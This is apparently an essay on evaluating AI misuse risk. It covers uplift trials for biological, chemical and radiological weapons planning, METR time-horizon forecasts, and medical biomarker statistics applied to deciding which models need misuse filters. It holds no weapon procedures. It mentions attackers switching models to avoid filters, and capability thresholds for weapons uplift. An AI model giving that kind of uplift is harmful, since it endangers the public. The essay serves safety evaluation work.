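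Other features of the trial made the task harder than it might be for a real attacker. Participants had at most 156 hours and could not study the subject at home or ask anyone for help. An attacker might spend a year on the project and become much better at using the models. The participants were paid volunteers who received a bonus for completing the study, but a person who wanted to make a weapon might be more persistent. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

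The average novice may be the wrong person to study. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety depends on how much a determined attacker gains, and an average over 77 volunteers could hide a large benefit to a few of them.

Trials with experts would be harder to run because, according to the METR post, experts are harder to recruit than novices, success at original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure, and original research needs closer oversight. This difficulty leaves a serious gap in testing for the higher thresholds in developers' policies. Anthropic's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, for example, concerns help for expert-backed teams, so a trial with undergraduates cannot establish whether a model has crossed it.

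### Later trials with stronger models

The models in Active Site's trial are now well over a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes found in the transcripts, and they expect that a new trial could show more uplift. The forecasters, after seeing the 2025 results, expected little change. They predicted a success rate with AI of 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Active Site plans to repeat the trial, but no repeat appears to have been published as of early December 2026.

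The trials that have appeared since then use easier tasks or different comparisons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a large study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. Non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, with or without an AI model, and specialists graded the plans without knowing which writers had used the model. The researchers had defined a "material" uplift as one that was both statistically significant and large enough to matter, and they confirmed one only for radiological weapons.

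A developer who tested only biology would have missed the effect, which is a reason not to summarise a model's danger in a single figure. But nobody carried out the plans, so the study provides little evidence about practical skill.

One of its two comparisons also lacks a control. To see whether the model helped people improve an existing plan, the researchers compared what the same people wrote on a first day without the model and a second day with it. The group that never had the model did not return for the second day, so some of any improvement could have come from the extra day's work. The other comparison, between people who started with the model and people who started without it, avoids this problem.

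Reflection, the company that developed the Beam model, ran a much smaller trial before releasing it. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, novices planned how to reconstruct a virus with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, an existing model. One person using Kimi earned about 85% of that group's combined score. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, though it acknowledged that the study was not statistically significant. That conclusion is too strong, because comparing two AI models can show whether the new one adds to the danger from those already available, but not how much either helps beyond the internet. The study also had very little statistical power, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers state what an uplift study has the power to show. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models.

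Comparing two models can still help researchers measure how fast uplift is growing. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The trial could be short because computers can score this AI research task immediately, whereas biology experiments that involve growing cells can't be sped up in the same way.

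It is also becoming harder to arrange a control group without AI. McCaslin and colleagues note that search engines increasingly include AI, and that participants may use commercial models after hours. Active Site blocked AI tools on the devices it supplied, and only four of the 76 people in the internet group reported using AI for the study. Excluding those four did not change the conclusions. A trial that let people use their own computers would probably have more trouble keeping the control group from using AI.

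### Cost and delay

The METR post puts the cost of Active Site's trial at $1.9 million. That is more than the estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test but less than the $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. Developers can reuse a benchmark, but a new trial needs new participants and another eight weeks. Setting up Active Site's trial took four people more than a year, and according to the post, the need for skilled staff is a greater obstacle than money.

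Four leading models came out while the trial was running. The AI group received two new models partway through, so the result applies to a changing set of models and cannot be attributed to any one of them. The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session.

This makes trials hard to use as a reference standard. Showing that a benchmark has at least 90% sensitivity takes 29 models known to be capable, and running a separate trial for each, at the price of the first, would cost about $55 million. Testing several models in one trial would save on fixed costs, but each model would need its own group of participants, and groups of 77 were already too small.

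The METR post proposes a compromise in which researchers run a large trial about every six months and developers rely on benchmarks in between. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using the accumulated results to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores:

*U* ≈ *β*<sub>1</sub>*B*<sub>1</sub> + *β*<sub>2</sub>*B*<sub>2</sub> + … + *β*<sub>*n*</sub>*B*<sub>*n*</sub>

Here *U* is the uplift ratio, each *B* is a benchmark score, and each *β* is a weight estimated from past trials. Developers would then run a new trial only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift was high. The approach is sensible, but it needs more trials than there are weights to estimate. With five benchmarks and two trials a year, researchers would wait three years for a sixth result, and even then the estimates would be very uncertain. Trials that tested several models separately would shorten the wait.

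Relying on benchmarks between trials also assumes that a developer can correct a mistake. If a trial shows that a model on the developer's own servers is more dangerous than its benchmark scores suggested, the developer can strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. It can't do that once people have downloaded the model, so the trial of a downloadable model would have to come before its release.

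## Forecasting how a capability and its harms will develop

A laboratory trial measures what people can do with existing models, often last year's. Stronger security or a new misuse filter may take many months to build, so a developer also needs to forecast what later models will be able to do. Doctors make similar forecasts when they decide how aggressively to treat a patient, and medical researchers have a standard way of checking the markers those forecasts rely on.

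### How researchers validate a prognostic marker

After a surgeon removes a man's prostate, the PSA in his blood should fall to almost nothing. If it rises again, some cancer has probably survived. Doctors then calculate the PSA's doubling time. A man whose PSA goes from 0.4 to 0.8 nanograms per millilitre in six months has a worse outlook than if it had taken two years. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group bases its PSA example on a 2001 study of doubling time.

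To validate the marker, researchers need a defined starting point, such as the date when PSA first rises after surgery. Otherwise some men would enter the study with more advanced cancer than others, and the doubling time might seem to predict outcomes that were really due to stage. The researchers then follow every man for a set period and record an outcome chosen in advance, such as the cancer spreading within five years. If they chose it afterwards, they could pick whichever outcome fit. The outcome also has to be something other than a later PSA reading, because a short doubling time almost guarantees a high PSA next year, but that doesn't show that the man will become ill.

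Suppose researchers follow 200 men for five years. They forecast that the cancer will spread in 40 of the 100 men with short doubling times and in 10 of the 100 with long ones. It spreads in 60 men in the first group and 15 in the second.

**Discrimination** is how well the forecasts separate people who have the outcome from people who don't. A common way to measure it is to pair every man whose cancer spread with every man whose cancer did not, then calculate the percentage of pairs in which the first man had the higher forecast, counting ties as half. Here the result is 74%, where guessing would give 50% and perfect forecasts 100%.

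**Calibration** is how closely the forecast probabilities match what happens. These forecasts are badly calibrated, because they implied 50 cases and there were 75. Raising them to 60% and 15% would fix the calibration without changing the discrimination, since the men would stay in the same order of risk. A doctor who told all 200 men that their risk was 37.5% would be right on average but could not tell which of them to treat.

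An AI developer deciding which of several model families to watch most closely needs a forecast with good discrimination, meaning one that ranks the families correctly. The developer needs good calibration to decide when to start work on security, because a forecast that always predicts capabilities a year too late doesn't help with that decision, even if its ranking is correct.

Finally, other researchers have to repeat the study on new patients. Gosho, Nagashima and Sato (2012), in *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research*, write that a marker's link with the outcome should appear repeatedly in independent studies, preferably across a range of clinical situations. Old records may be enough to identify a marker, but confirming its usefulness may require a study that follows patients forward in time. They also warn that highly cited biomarker studies, many of them small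 and among the first on their subject, often greatly overstate the link.

### Three forecasts about AI

A forecast of how a danger will develop may cover the abilities of a released model, the abilities of its successors, or the harm that people do with any of these models. Each kind of forecast needs different follow-up data.

A released model can become more useful to an attacker even if nobody changes it, because people write better prompts, build better tools and learn to run many copies together. The developer can track this, much as a doctor follows one patient, by saving a copy of the model at release and retesting it every few months on the same questions with the best tools then available. If most past models had gained 5 to 15 percentage points in their first year, a developer whose new model scored 45% could estimate the chance that it would later pass a cut-off of 55%.

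METR's series of measurements doesn't provide this kind of follow-up. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff use a small set of practice tasks to choose each model's tools and then run the full test, so the result reflects the tools available at the time. Some evidence suggests that later gains can be large. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, when the best model's measured limit was about 12 hours. But those jobs had unusually precise specifications, so better methods of use may explain only part of the difference.

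To make forecasts about successor models, the developer needs the release dates of past models and their scores on one unchanged test. Much more of this data exists, and most published forecasts rely on it. If the model family still lacks the capability, the forecast is strictly a susceptibility claim.

Forecasts of harm need a record of harmful events. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database draw largely on news reports, so they miss attacks that nobody noticed or disclosed. Their counts can also change for reasons unrelated to danger. When doctors began to screen healthy men with PSA tests, recorded prostate cancers jumped because the tests found cancers that doctors would otherwise have missed. If reports of AI-assisted break-ins doubled next year, the cause might be more attacks, more users or better detection. A useful record would therefore include how many people used each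 model and how hard investigators looked for incidents.

Cyberattacks are common enough to count, but we learn almost nothing from follow-up when the harm is a rare catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's first survey gave two estimates of yearly epidemic risk, 0.3% without new AI capabilities and 1.5% with them. Ten years without an epidemic would have a probability of 97% at the lower risk and 86% at the higher one, so they would reduce the odds that the higher figure is correct by only about 11%. Reducing those odds tenfold would take about 190 years without an epidemic.

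### METR's time horizons

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's **time horizon** is the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours, since models usually finish several times faster than people.

METR pays professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. The professionals have little background knowledge of the project, like new employees. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) examined the 228 tasks that METR used until May 2026, mostly software tasks, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Each task typically had about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's figure instead.

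Each model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *α* − *β* log<sub>2</sub> *t*

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes, *α* reflects the model's ability, and *β* is how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50% when the right-hand side is zero, so the time horizon is 2<sup>*α*/*β*</sup> minutes. If *α* = 6 and *β* = 1, the horizon is 64 minutes. The model would succeed on only 12% of tasks that take a person 256 minutes, and its chance of success would reach 80% only on tasks of about 25 minutes or less.

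METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025.

The update also warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. One reason is that models now pass most of the older tasks, so few failures remain to show their limits. In May, METR labelled any reading above 16 hours on those tasks unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Longer tasks help, but calibrating them takes a lot of skilled work. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 160 hours would require 16,000 hours, or about eight years for one person.

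Work that has no checkable answer is also hard to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecast based on coding tasks may therefore overestimate how well models will do tasks that require judgement.

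### From a trend to a lead time

Suppose a developer wants to know when a model will manage tasks that take a person 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. Going from 27 to 160 hours takes log<sub>2</sub>(160/27), or about 2.6, doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the model would get there in about 9 months, in late August 2027. At METR's first estimate of seven months per doubling, it would take 18 months, until May 2028. If stronger security takes a year to build and the developer starts now, it will be ready three months too late at the faster rate and six months early at the slower one.

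A forecast depends on the starting time horizon as much as on the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less certain. If METR's human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. The table shows how an error of that size would change the number of months until a model reaches 160 hours.

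| True horizon in November 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4.8 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 14 | 18 | 26 |
| 27 hours | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| 62 hours | 5 | 7 | 10 |

The middle rate comes from *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies METR's approach to a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Horizons on that benchmark doubled every 4.8 months, with a 95% interval from 3.8 to 5.8, for models released between June 2023 and February 2026. This is some evidence that rapid growth is not limited to METR's tasks. But the horizons themselves differ a lot between the two benchmarks. GPT-5's was 14.5 hours on WeirdML and about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's tasks. A developer who took the trend from one benchmark and the starting point from another could easily misjudge when a model will reach a threshold by a year or more.

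The gap between benchmarks and ordinary work may be larger still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), the commentator Ramez Naam compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest rate, and Naam finds that the gap is growing. The comparison mixes different kinds of task and ways of measuring success, so the exact ratios mean little. But METR also finds models do worse on messier tasks, and worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check scores it.

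Equal proportional increases in task length may also not be equal increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI models as tasks taking 30 minutes, while difficulty rises steadily over most of the remaining range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Cotra suggests that something similar could happen with very long tasks, because a month-long project is easier to divide into separate pieces than an hour of debugging. If models can do each piece and keep good records, going from 27 to 160 hours might be easier than earlier increases of the same proportion.

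The trend could also speed up if AI models do more of the research that improves them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities at the company are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the increase is probably due to AI, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Moderate acceleration makes little difference to a lead time this short. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the 9.2 months would become 8.5.

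A bigger problem is that developers don't define their thresholds in hours. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, for example, describes attacks on well-defended systems. Extrapolating METR's trend predicts a future time horizon, just as extrapolating PSA measurements predicts a future PSA level, so a developer needs separate evidence of what models with that horizon can do.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is closer to METR's measurements, but it mixes diagnosis with prognosis. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a model meets the threshold when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In November the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's published range of 1.3 to 3 extends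 below and above two, so it doesn't show whether the threshold has been met.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

METR's original trend was too slow. A task length of one hour in March 2025, doubling every seven months, would have reached about 7 hours by November 2026, not 27. The error was already visible in 2025, when four models listed in CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* reached the predicted task length one to three months early.

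Others expected faster progress than occurred. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt revisited arguments for very fast progress that he had found fairly convincing. If they had been right, models might have had an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, when GPT-5 had just reached a little over two hours. He estimated that horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024.

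In January 2026 Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between about 15 and 40 hours. In February METR published the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and by March she considered her forecast much too low. She guessed that the figure would be over 100 hours if anyone could measure it. METR's November estimate of 27 hours is close to her first forecast and far below her second. The comparison is imperfect because METR changed its tasks in between and the year isn't over. Still, she seems to have given too much weight to one noisy reading. After a single surprising PSA result, a doctor would usually repeat the test before changing the prognosis.

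Calculating a rate from two readings is similarly risky. Horizons appear to have doubled every two and a half months from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026, but only about every eight months from Opus 4.6 to November's 27 hours. Noise and the new tasks probably explain more of this difference than a real slowdown does. Changing the tasks can also affect a trend fitted to many models. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

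These cases are too few to show whether anyone's forecasts are well calibrated. Cotra's 60% range contained the November figure, but one success is weak evidence. Even with ten forecasts, a forecaster whose 60% ranges contain the result only 40% of the time would have about a 17% chance of getting at least six right. To build a record that could show calibration, developers would have to publish many forecasts, each specifying the test, the date and the models that count.

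### Few models, closely related

One objection to treating AI models as patients is that they are too few and too alike. Nguyen and Fithian had only 26 models, many from the same few developers. A new release often reuses its predecessor's training data and methods, so if one version does unexpectedly well on a test, the next probably will too.

Results for AI models from the same developer can be correlated, as can results for patients from the same family or hospital. The correction is the same as for test prompts written from one template. For example, a study might test 25 models, five from each of five developers. If results within a developer have a correlation of 0.5, the 25 models provide as much information as about eight independent ones. An uncertainty range that ignored this would be too narrow by a factor of about 1.7.

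Researchers can also build the forecast on data from all but one hospital, then test it on the one they left out. AI evaluators could do the same with developers. They might use every company's models except Google's to estimate how long a model family takes to go from a one-hour horizon to a six-hour one, then check the estimate against Google's releases. That increase is proportionally about the same as the one from 27 to 160 hours, and several developers have probably already made it, so the evaluators would not have to wait for new models.

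This method works fairly well with shared ancestry, but less well with changes that affect every developer at once. Reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a reward for correct answers, has driven recent gains in coding and mathematics, and all the leading developers use it. If reinforcement learning stopped producing gains, forecasts for every company could fail together. The medical equivalent would be all the men in all the hospitals starting the same new drug in the same year, but medical researchers could look for an earlier group of patients or another country where nobody used the drug. No such group exists for the most capable AI models, so the only truly new population is next year's models.

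A trend over time can support a forecast a few doublings ahead better than one many doublings ahead. The developer should also make the forecast's range wider than the statistical estimate, to allow for a change in methods that has no precedent in the data.

### Forecasts that prevent what they predict

Another objection is that a good forecast may look wrong because people act on it. Suppose doctors forecast that cancer will spread in 40 of 100 men with short PSA doubling times if they get no further treatment. Because of the forecast, the doctors give 50 of the men radiotherapy, which halves their risk. Cancer then spreads in about 30 men. Anyone who ignored the radiotherapy would conclude that the forecast was too high, although it was right.

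Medical researchers deal with this partly by stating which treatment the forecast assumes. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group notes that the strength of a prognostic link can depend on background therapy. Researchers also record when each man starts a new treatment, and they can check the forecast on a trial's control group or on records from before the treatment existed. Looking only at untreated men is less reliable, because doctors tend to treat the men who seem most at risk.

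These methods work quite well for forecasting capability. A developer can forecast that its models will cross a threshold in nine months if training continues as planned. If it then pauses training for three months and the models cross the threshold after twelve, the forecast was accurate. The developer knows how long it paused, and companies that kept training provide a rough comparison.

A forecast can also speed up what it predicts. Nguyen and Fithian write that METR's chart helped prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development, but they presume it also convinced many people that AI investments would pay off. More investment means more computing power for training, which would make the trend steeper. Forecasters should therefore state how much spending on training they assume, as well as which safeguards.

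Medicine's methods are much less helpful for forecasting harm. If developers add misuse filters after a warning and no attack follows, evaluators can't observe what would have happened without the filters. They could compare models that have filters with downloadable models that don't, but attackers who encounter a filter may switch models, which would make the filters look more effective than they are.

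Developers can publish two forecasts in advance, one with the planned safeguards and one without, and name events that should come before the harm and that the safeguards would not prevent. For instance, if the danger is real, a misuse filter should start to block serious attempts to get help with a weapon. Some blocked requests will come from curious people or scientists, so trained staff would have to review a sample. If they find almost no serious attempts over several years, the forecaster can't fairly credit the filter with preventing a wave of attacks.

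## Predicting which models or users a safeguard will help

Forecasts help a developer decide when to have a misuse filter ready, but the developer must also decide which models should get it. The predictive statement about the virology questions was that the developer should use the filter only on models above a set score. This makes sense if the filter prevents more harm on those models than on low-scoring ones. Results from filtered models alone can't show whether it does.

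### Why results from treated patients are not enough

Suppose 60% of patients with a certain marker survive for five years on a new drug, compared with 40% of patients without it. This doesn't show that the drug works better in people with the marker, because they might have lived longer on any drug. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group illustrates the problem with four patterns, each shown in the table with invented survival rates.

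| Pattern | With the marker: old drug | With the marker: new drug | Without it: old drug | Without it: new drug | Extra gain with the marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prognostic only | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| Prognostic and predictive | 30% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 30 points |
| Quantitative interaction | 30% | 60% | 30% | 40% | 20 points |
| Qualitative interaction | 42% | 60% | 42% | 40% | 20 points |

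Three of the rows have identical results for the new drug, 60% and 40%, but they support different treatment decisions. If the marker is only prognostic, the new drug is no better than the old one for anyone. In a **quantitative interaction**, the new drug helps everyone but helps people with the marker more, so doctors would probably give it to all patients unless its cost or side effects outweighed the smaller gain for those without the marker. The marker is most useful for choosing a treatment in a **qualitative interaction**, where the new drug helps people with the marker and does nothing for the others or slightly harms them.

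In the remaining row, only people with the marker benefit from switching to the new drug, because they do badly on the old one. Results from the new drug alone are misleading in the opposite way here. They make the marker look irrelevant, because everyone on that drug does equally well.

To distinguish these patterns, researchers need results on each drug for people with and without the marker. They should also assign the drugs at random, because otherwise doctors might give the new one mainly to the sickest patients.

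### The interaction term

A short equation describes all four patterns:

*y* = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>*M* + *b*<sub>2</sub>*T* + *b*<sub>3</sub>*MT*

Here *y* is the outcome, *M* is 1 for patients with the marker and 0 for the rest, and *T* is 1 for the new drug and 0 for the old one. The first term, *b*<sub>0</sub>, is the outcome on the old drug for patients without the marker. The marker's prognostic value is *b*<sub>1</sub>, the difference it makes to the outcome on the old drug.

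The new drug changes the outcome by *b*<sub>2</sub> in patients without the marker and by *b*<sub>2</sub> + *b*<sub>3</sub> in patients with it. So *b*<sub>3</sub>, the **marker-by-treatment interaction**, is the drug's extra effect in patients with the marker. If *b*<sub>3</sub> is zero, the marker is not predictive, however large *b*<sub>1</sub> is.

The equation also shows why studying more treated patients doesn't help. If everyone gets the new drug, *T* is always 1 and the equation becomes

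*y* = (*b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>) + (*b*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>3</sub>)*M*

The data then determine only the sum of *b*<sub>1</sub> and *b*<sub>3</sub>. In the table, that sum is 20 points for the purely prognostic marker and for both markers with a named interaction.

How to use a marker depends on *b*<sub>2</sub> as well as *b*<sub>3</sub>. *b*<sub>3</sub> is 20 points for both the quantitative and the qualitative interaction, but *b*<sub>2</sub>, the new drug's effect in patients without the marker, is 10 points in the first and −2 in the second. Jóźwiak, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Cox proportional hazards regression in small studies of predictive biomarkers*, write that a marker needs a qualitative interaction to guide the choice of treatment. That is a little too strict for a safeguard that costs money, since a developer might reasonably decide that a small benefit isn't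 worth the expense.

### A mutation that reversed which drug was better

A trial of the lung cancer drug gefitinib is a clear example of a qualitative interaction. Mok, Wu and colleagues (2009), in *Gefitinib or Carboplatin–Paclitaxel in Pulmonary Adenocarcinoma*, randomly assigned 1,217 patients in East Asia to gefitinib or standard chemotherapy. All had advanced cancer and had smoked little or not at all. Gefitinib blocks EGFR, a protein that can drive tumour growth and whose gene is mutated in some tumours.

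The main outcome was the time until a patient's cancer progressed or the patient died. A hazard ratio compares how quickly this happened in the two groups, and a ratio below 1 favours gefitinib. The table also gives the share of patients whose tumours responded to treatment.

| Patients | Number | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | Response to gefitinib | Response to chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
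| Everyone | 1,217 | 0.74 (0.65–0.85) | 43.0% | 32.2% |
| With the mutation | 261 | 0.48 (0.36–0.64) | 71.2% | 47.3% |
| Without the mutation | 176 | 2.85 (2.05–3.98) | 1.1% | 23.5% |

Gefitinib was better on average, but in patients without the mutation it nearly tripled the rate of progression or death (P < 0.001 for the interaction between treatment and mutation status). A doctor who knew only the average would have given many patients the worse drug.

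Putting the response rates into the equation, with *M* for the mutation and *T* for gefitinib, gives *b*<sub>0</sub> = 23.5, *b*<sub>1</sub> = 23.8, *b*<sub>2</sub> = −22.4 and *b*<sub>3</sub> = 46.3. Among patients on gefitinib, those with the mutation had a response rate 70 percentage points higher than those without it. The gap among patients on chemotherapy was about a third as large, so a study of gefitinib patients alone would have exaggerated how well the mutation predicts the drug's benefit.

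The researchers had usable mutation results for only 36% of the patients and had planned the biomarker analysis as exploratory. But these patients resembled the rest, and the interaction is so large that missing data seem unlikely to explain it. The advantage did not extend to overall survival. The *Review of EGFR TKIs in Metastatic NSCLC, Including Ongoing Trials* reports that patients with the mutation lived a median of 21.6 months on gefitinib and 21.9 on chemotherapy, most likely because many switched treatments once their cancer progressed. A claim that a marker is predictive should therefore specify the outcome as well as the treatment.

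### The same calculation for a safeguard

Suppose a developer tests a misuse filter on models with high and low virology scores and measures the harm rate, which is the share of novices who complete a harmless task that stands in for a dangerous one. The rates in this example are invented.

| Models | Harm rate without the filter | With the filter | Reduction by subtraction | Reduction by division |
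|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring | 40% | 20% | 20 points | Half |
| Low-scoring | 10% | 5% | 5 points | Half |

A developer who saw only the filtered models would find four times as much harm on the high-scoring ones as on the low-scoring ones. She might conclude that the filter fails on high-scoring models and remove it from them, although it prevents the most harm there.

Whether the score is predictive depends on how she measures the filter's effect. If she uses the difference in harm rates, *b*<sub>3</sub> is −15 points, so the score is predictive. If she uses the ratio, the filter halves harm in both groups, so there is no interaction. If she uses the odds, as statisticians often do, there is a small interaction, because the filter multiplies the odds of harm by 0.38 on high-scoring models and by 0.47 on low-scoring ones.

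Subtraction is the right choice for deciding where to spend a limited budget, because it shows that the filter prevents 200 successes per 1,000 attempts on high-scoring models and only 50 on low-scoring ones. Division may be more useful for estimating what the filter will do on a new model, if it has halved harm on every model so far. In this example, the score helps only by showing how much harm there is to halve. It does not measure how well the filter itself works, and a good forecast of harm would be just as useful. The developer should choose between subtraction and division before running the test, because otherwise she could pick whichever one makes her marker look predictive.

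Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues (2018) warn in *Distinguishing prognostic and predictive biomarkers* that doctors who mistake a prognostic marker for a predictive one may restrict a drug to some patients when everyone should have it. A developer who makes the same mistake with evaluation scores could leave low-scoring models unfiltered, even though an inexpensive filter would halve the harm from them too.

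Now suppose that the filter raises the harm rate for low-scoring models from 10% to 12%. This could happen if weak models waste novices' time with confident but wrong advice, and a blocked novice turns to a better source. With equal numbers of users on each group of models, the average harm rate is 25% with no filter, 16% if the developer filters every model and 15% if she filters only the high-scoring ones. Comparing only the average harm rates with and without the filter would still favour filtering every model, and would miss the increase in harm from the low-scoring ones.

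This interaction is qualitative, so it doesn't depend on the scale. The filter reduces harm in one group and increases it in the other whether she subtracts or divides. The filtered results alone, 20% and 12%, would again suggest that the filter works better on the weak models.

### Designing the study

A trial's design determines which claims it can support. In *Predictors of Benefit from Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Urothelial Carcinoma*, a review of bladder cancer research, Novacescu, Musta and colleagues (2026) distinguish three designs.

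- A **marker-stratified** trial randomises patients with and without the marker, so researchers can estimate *b*<sub>3</sub>.
- An **enrichment** trial randomises only patients with the marker. It can show that a treatment works for them, but not that it would fail in anyone else.
- A **marker-strategy** trial randomises patients between care that uses the marker and care that ignores it. It tests whether using the marker improves results.

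*Gefitinib or chemotherapy for non-small-cell lung cancer with mutated EGFR* (2010) reports a later enrichment trial, in which all 230 patients had the mutation. Gefitinib again delayed progression for longer than chemotherapy. This was further evidence for the drug in those patients, but on its own the trial could not show whether the drug's benefit depended on the mutation, because it included no patients without it.

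Current AI practice is at best like an enrichment trial. Under the if-then rules in their safety frameworks, developers add strong safeguards to models that reach a threshold and then test the safeguards only on those models, so they learn little about how the same safeguards would affect weaker models.

To find out whether virology scores are predictive, a developer would need to choose the models, the safeguard and the outcome, and then run a marker-stratified study.

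The models should come from several developers and have a wide range of scores, with plenty near the proposed cut-off. High-scoring models tend to be larger and newer, and the developer can't assign scores at random, so an interaction between score and filter wouldn't prove that virology knowledge makes the filter more useful. The interaction can still show where to use the filter if new models resemble the tested ones, but it may mislead for an unusual model, such as a small one trained heavily on biology.

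The safeguard should be a single version of one filter, and the models' other protections should be identical. Otherwise, differences in either could be mistaken for an effect of the scores.

The most convincing outcome to measure would be novices' success in a laboratory. Experts' ratings of how useful the models' answers are would be cheaper to collect, but a lower rating doesn't necessarily mean less harm.

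### Why an interaction needs a larger sample

To estimate a filter's average effect, researchers compare two halves of the sample, one with the filter and one without. To estimate an interaction, they compare four quarters, and the average for a quarter is less certain than the average for a half. If there are *n* participants and outcomes vary equally in every group, with variance *σ*<sup>2</sup>, then:

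- Variance of the average effect = 2 × *σ*<sup>2</sup>/(*n*/2) = 4*σ*<sup>2</sup>/*n*
- Variance of the interaction = 4 × *σ*<sup>2</sup>/(*n*/4) = 16*σ*<sup>2</sup>/*n*

Detecting an interaction as large as the average effect takes four times the sample needed to detect the average effect itself, which matches the rule of thumb that Novacescu and colleagues give. Detecting an interaction half as large takes 16 times the sample. The required sample also grows when the marker is rare. If only 20% of participants use a high-scoring model, the factor of four becomes 6.25.

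Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Phase II Cancer Clinical Trials to Validate Predictive Biomarkers*, derive sample-size formulas for trials with yes-or-no outcomes. They calculate that a planned lung cancer trial with a treatment-biomarker interaction of 29 percentage points needs 276 patients if researchers measure the interaction by subtracting response rates.

With the invented harm rates of 40%, 20%, 10% and 5%, the same formula gives about 1,000 participants for a 90% chance of detecting the interaction at the usual 5% significance level. This is less than four times the roughly 360 needed to detect the average effect, because the interaction (15 percentage points) is larger than the average effect (12.5 points). If the developer measured effects as odds ratios, the interaction would be much weaker and she would need about 33,000 participants. By comparison, Active Site's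 laboratory trial had 153.

Even 1,000 participants would not be enough if they used only two models, because any difference in the filter's effect might come from some other feature of those models, such as how they phrase their answers. Suppose the filter's effect typically differs by 10 points between models with similar scores. The developer would then need about ten unrelated models in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a 15-point interaction, even if she measured the effect on each model perfectly. She would need more if some of the models were closely related.

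Small studies can also give biased estimates. Jóźwiak and colleagues simulated trials of 200 to 1,000 patients and found that the standard method misestimated the interaction by up to 72% in some of the smaller ones. They recommend a correction that reduces the bias and makes real interactions easier to detect. Without it, researchers may abandon a good marker after an inconclusive study.

### Running the same model with and without a safeguard

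Medical researchers can't observe how a patient on gefitinib would have done on chemotherapy over the same months, so they have to compare different patients. But a developer can run the same model with and without a filter or, if the filter reads finished answers, compare the same answers before and after filtering. The developer can then measure the filter's effect on each model directly, without noise from differences in the models' starting harm rates.

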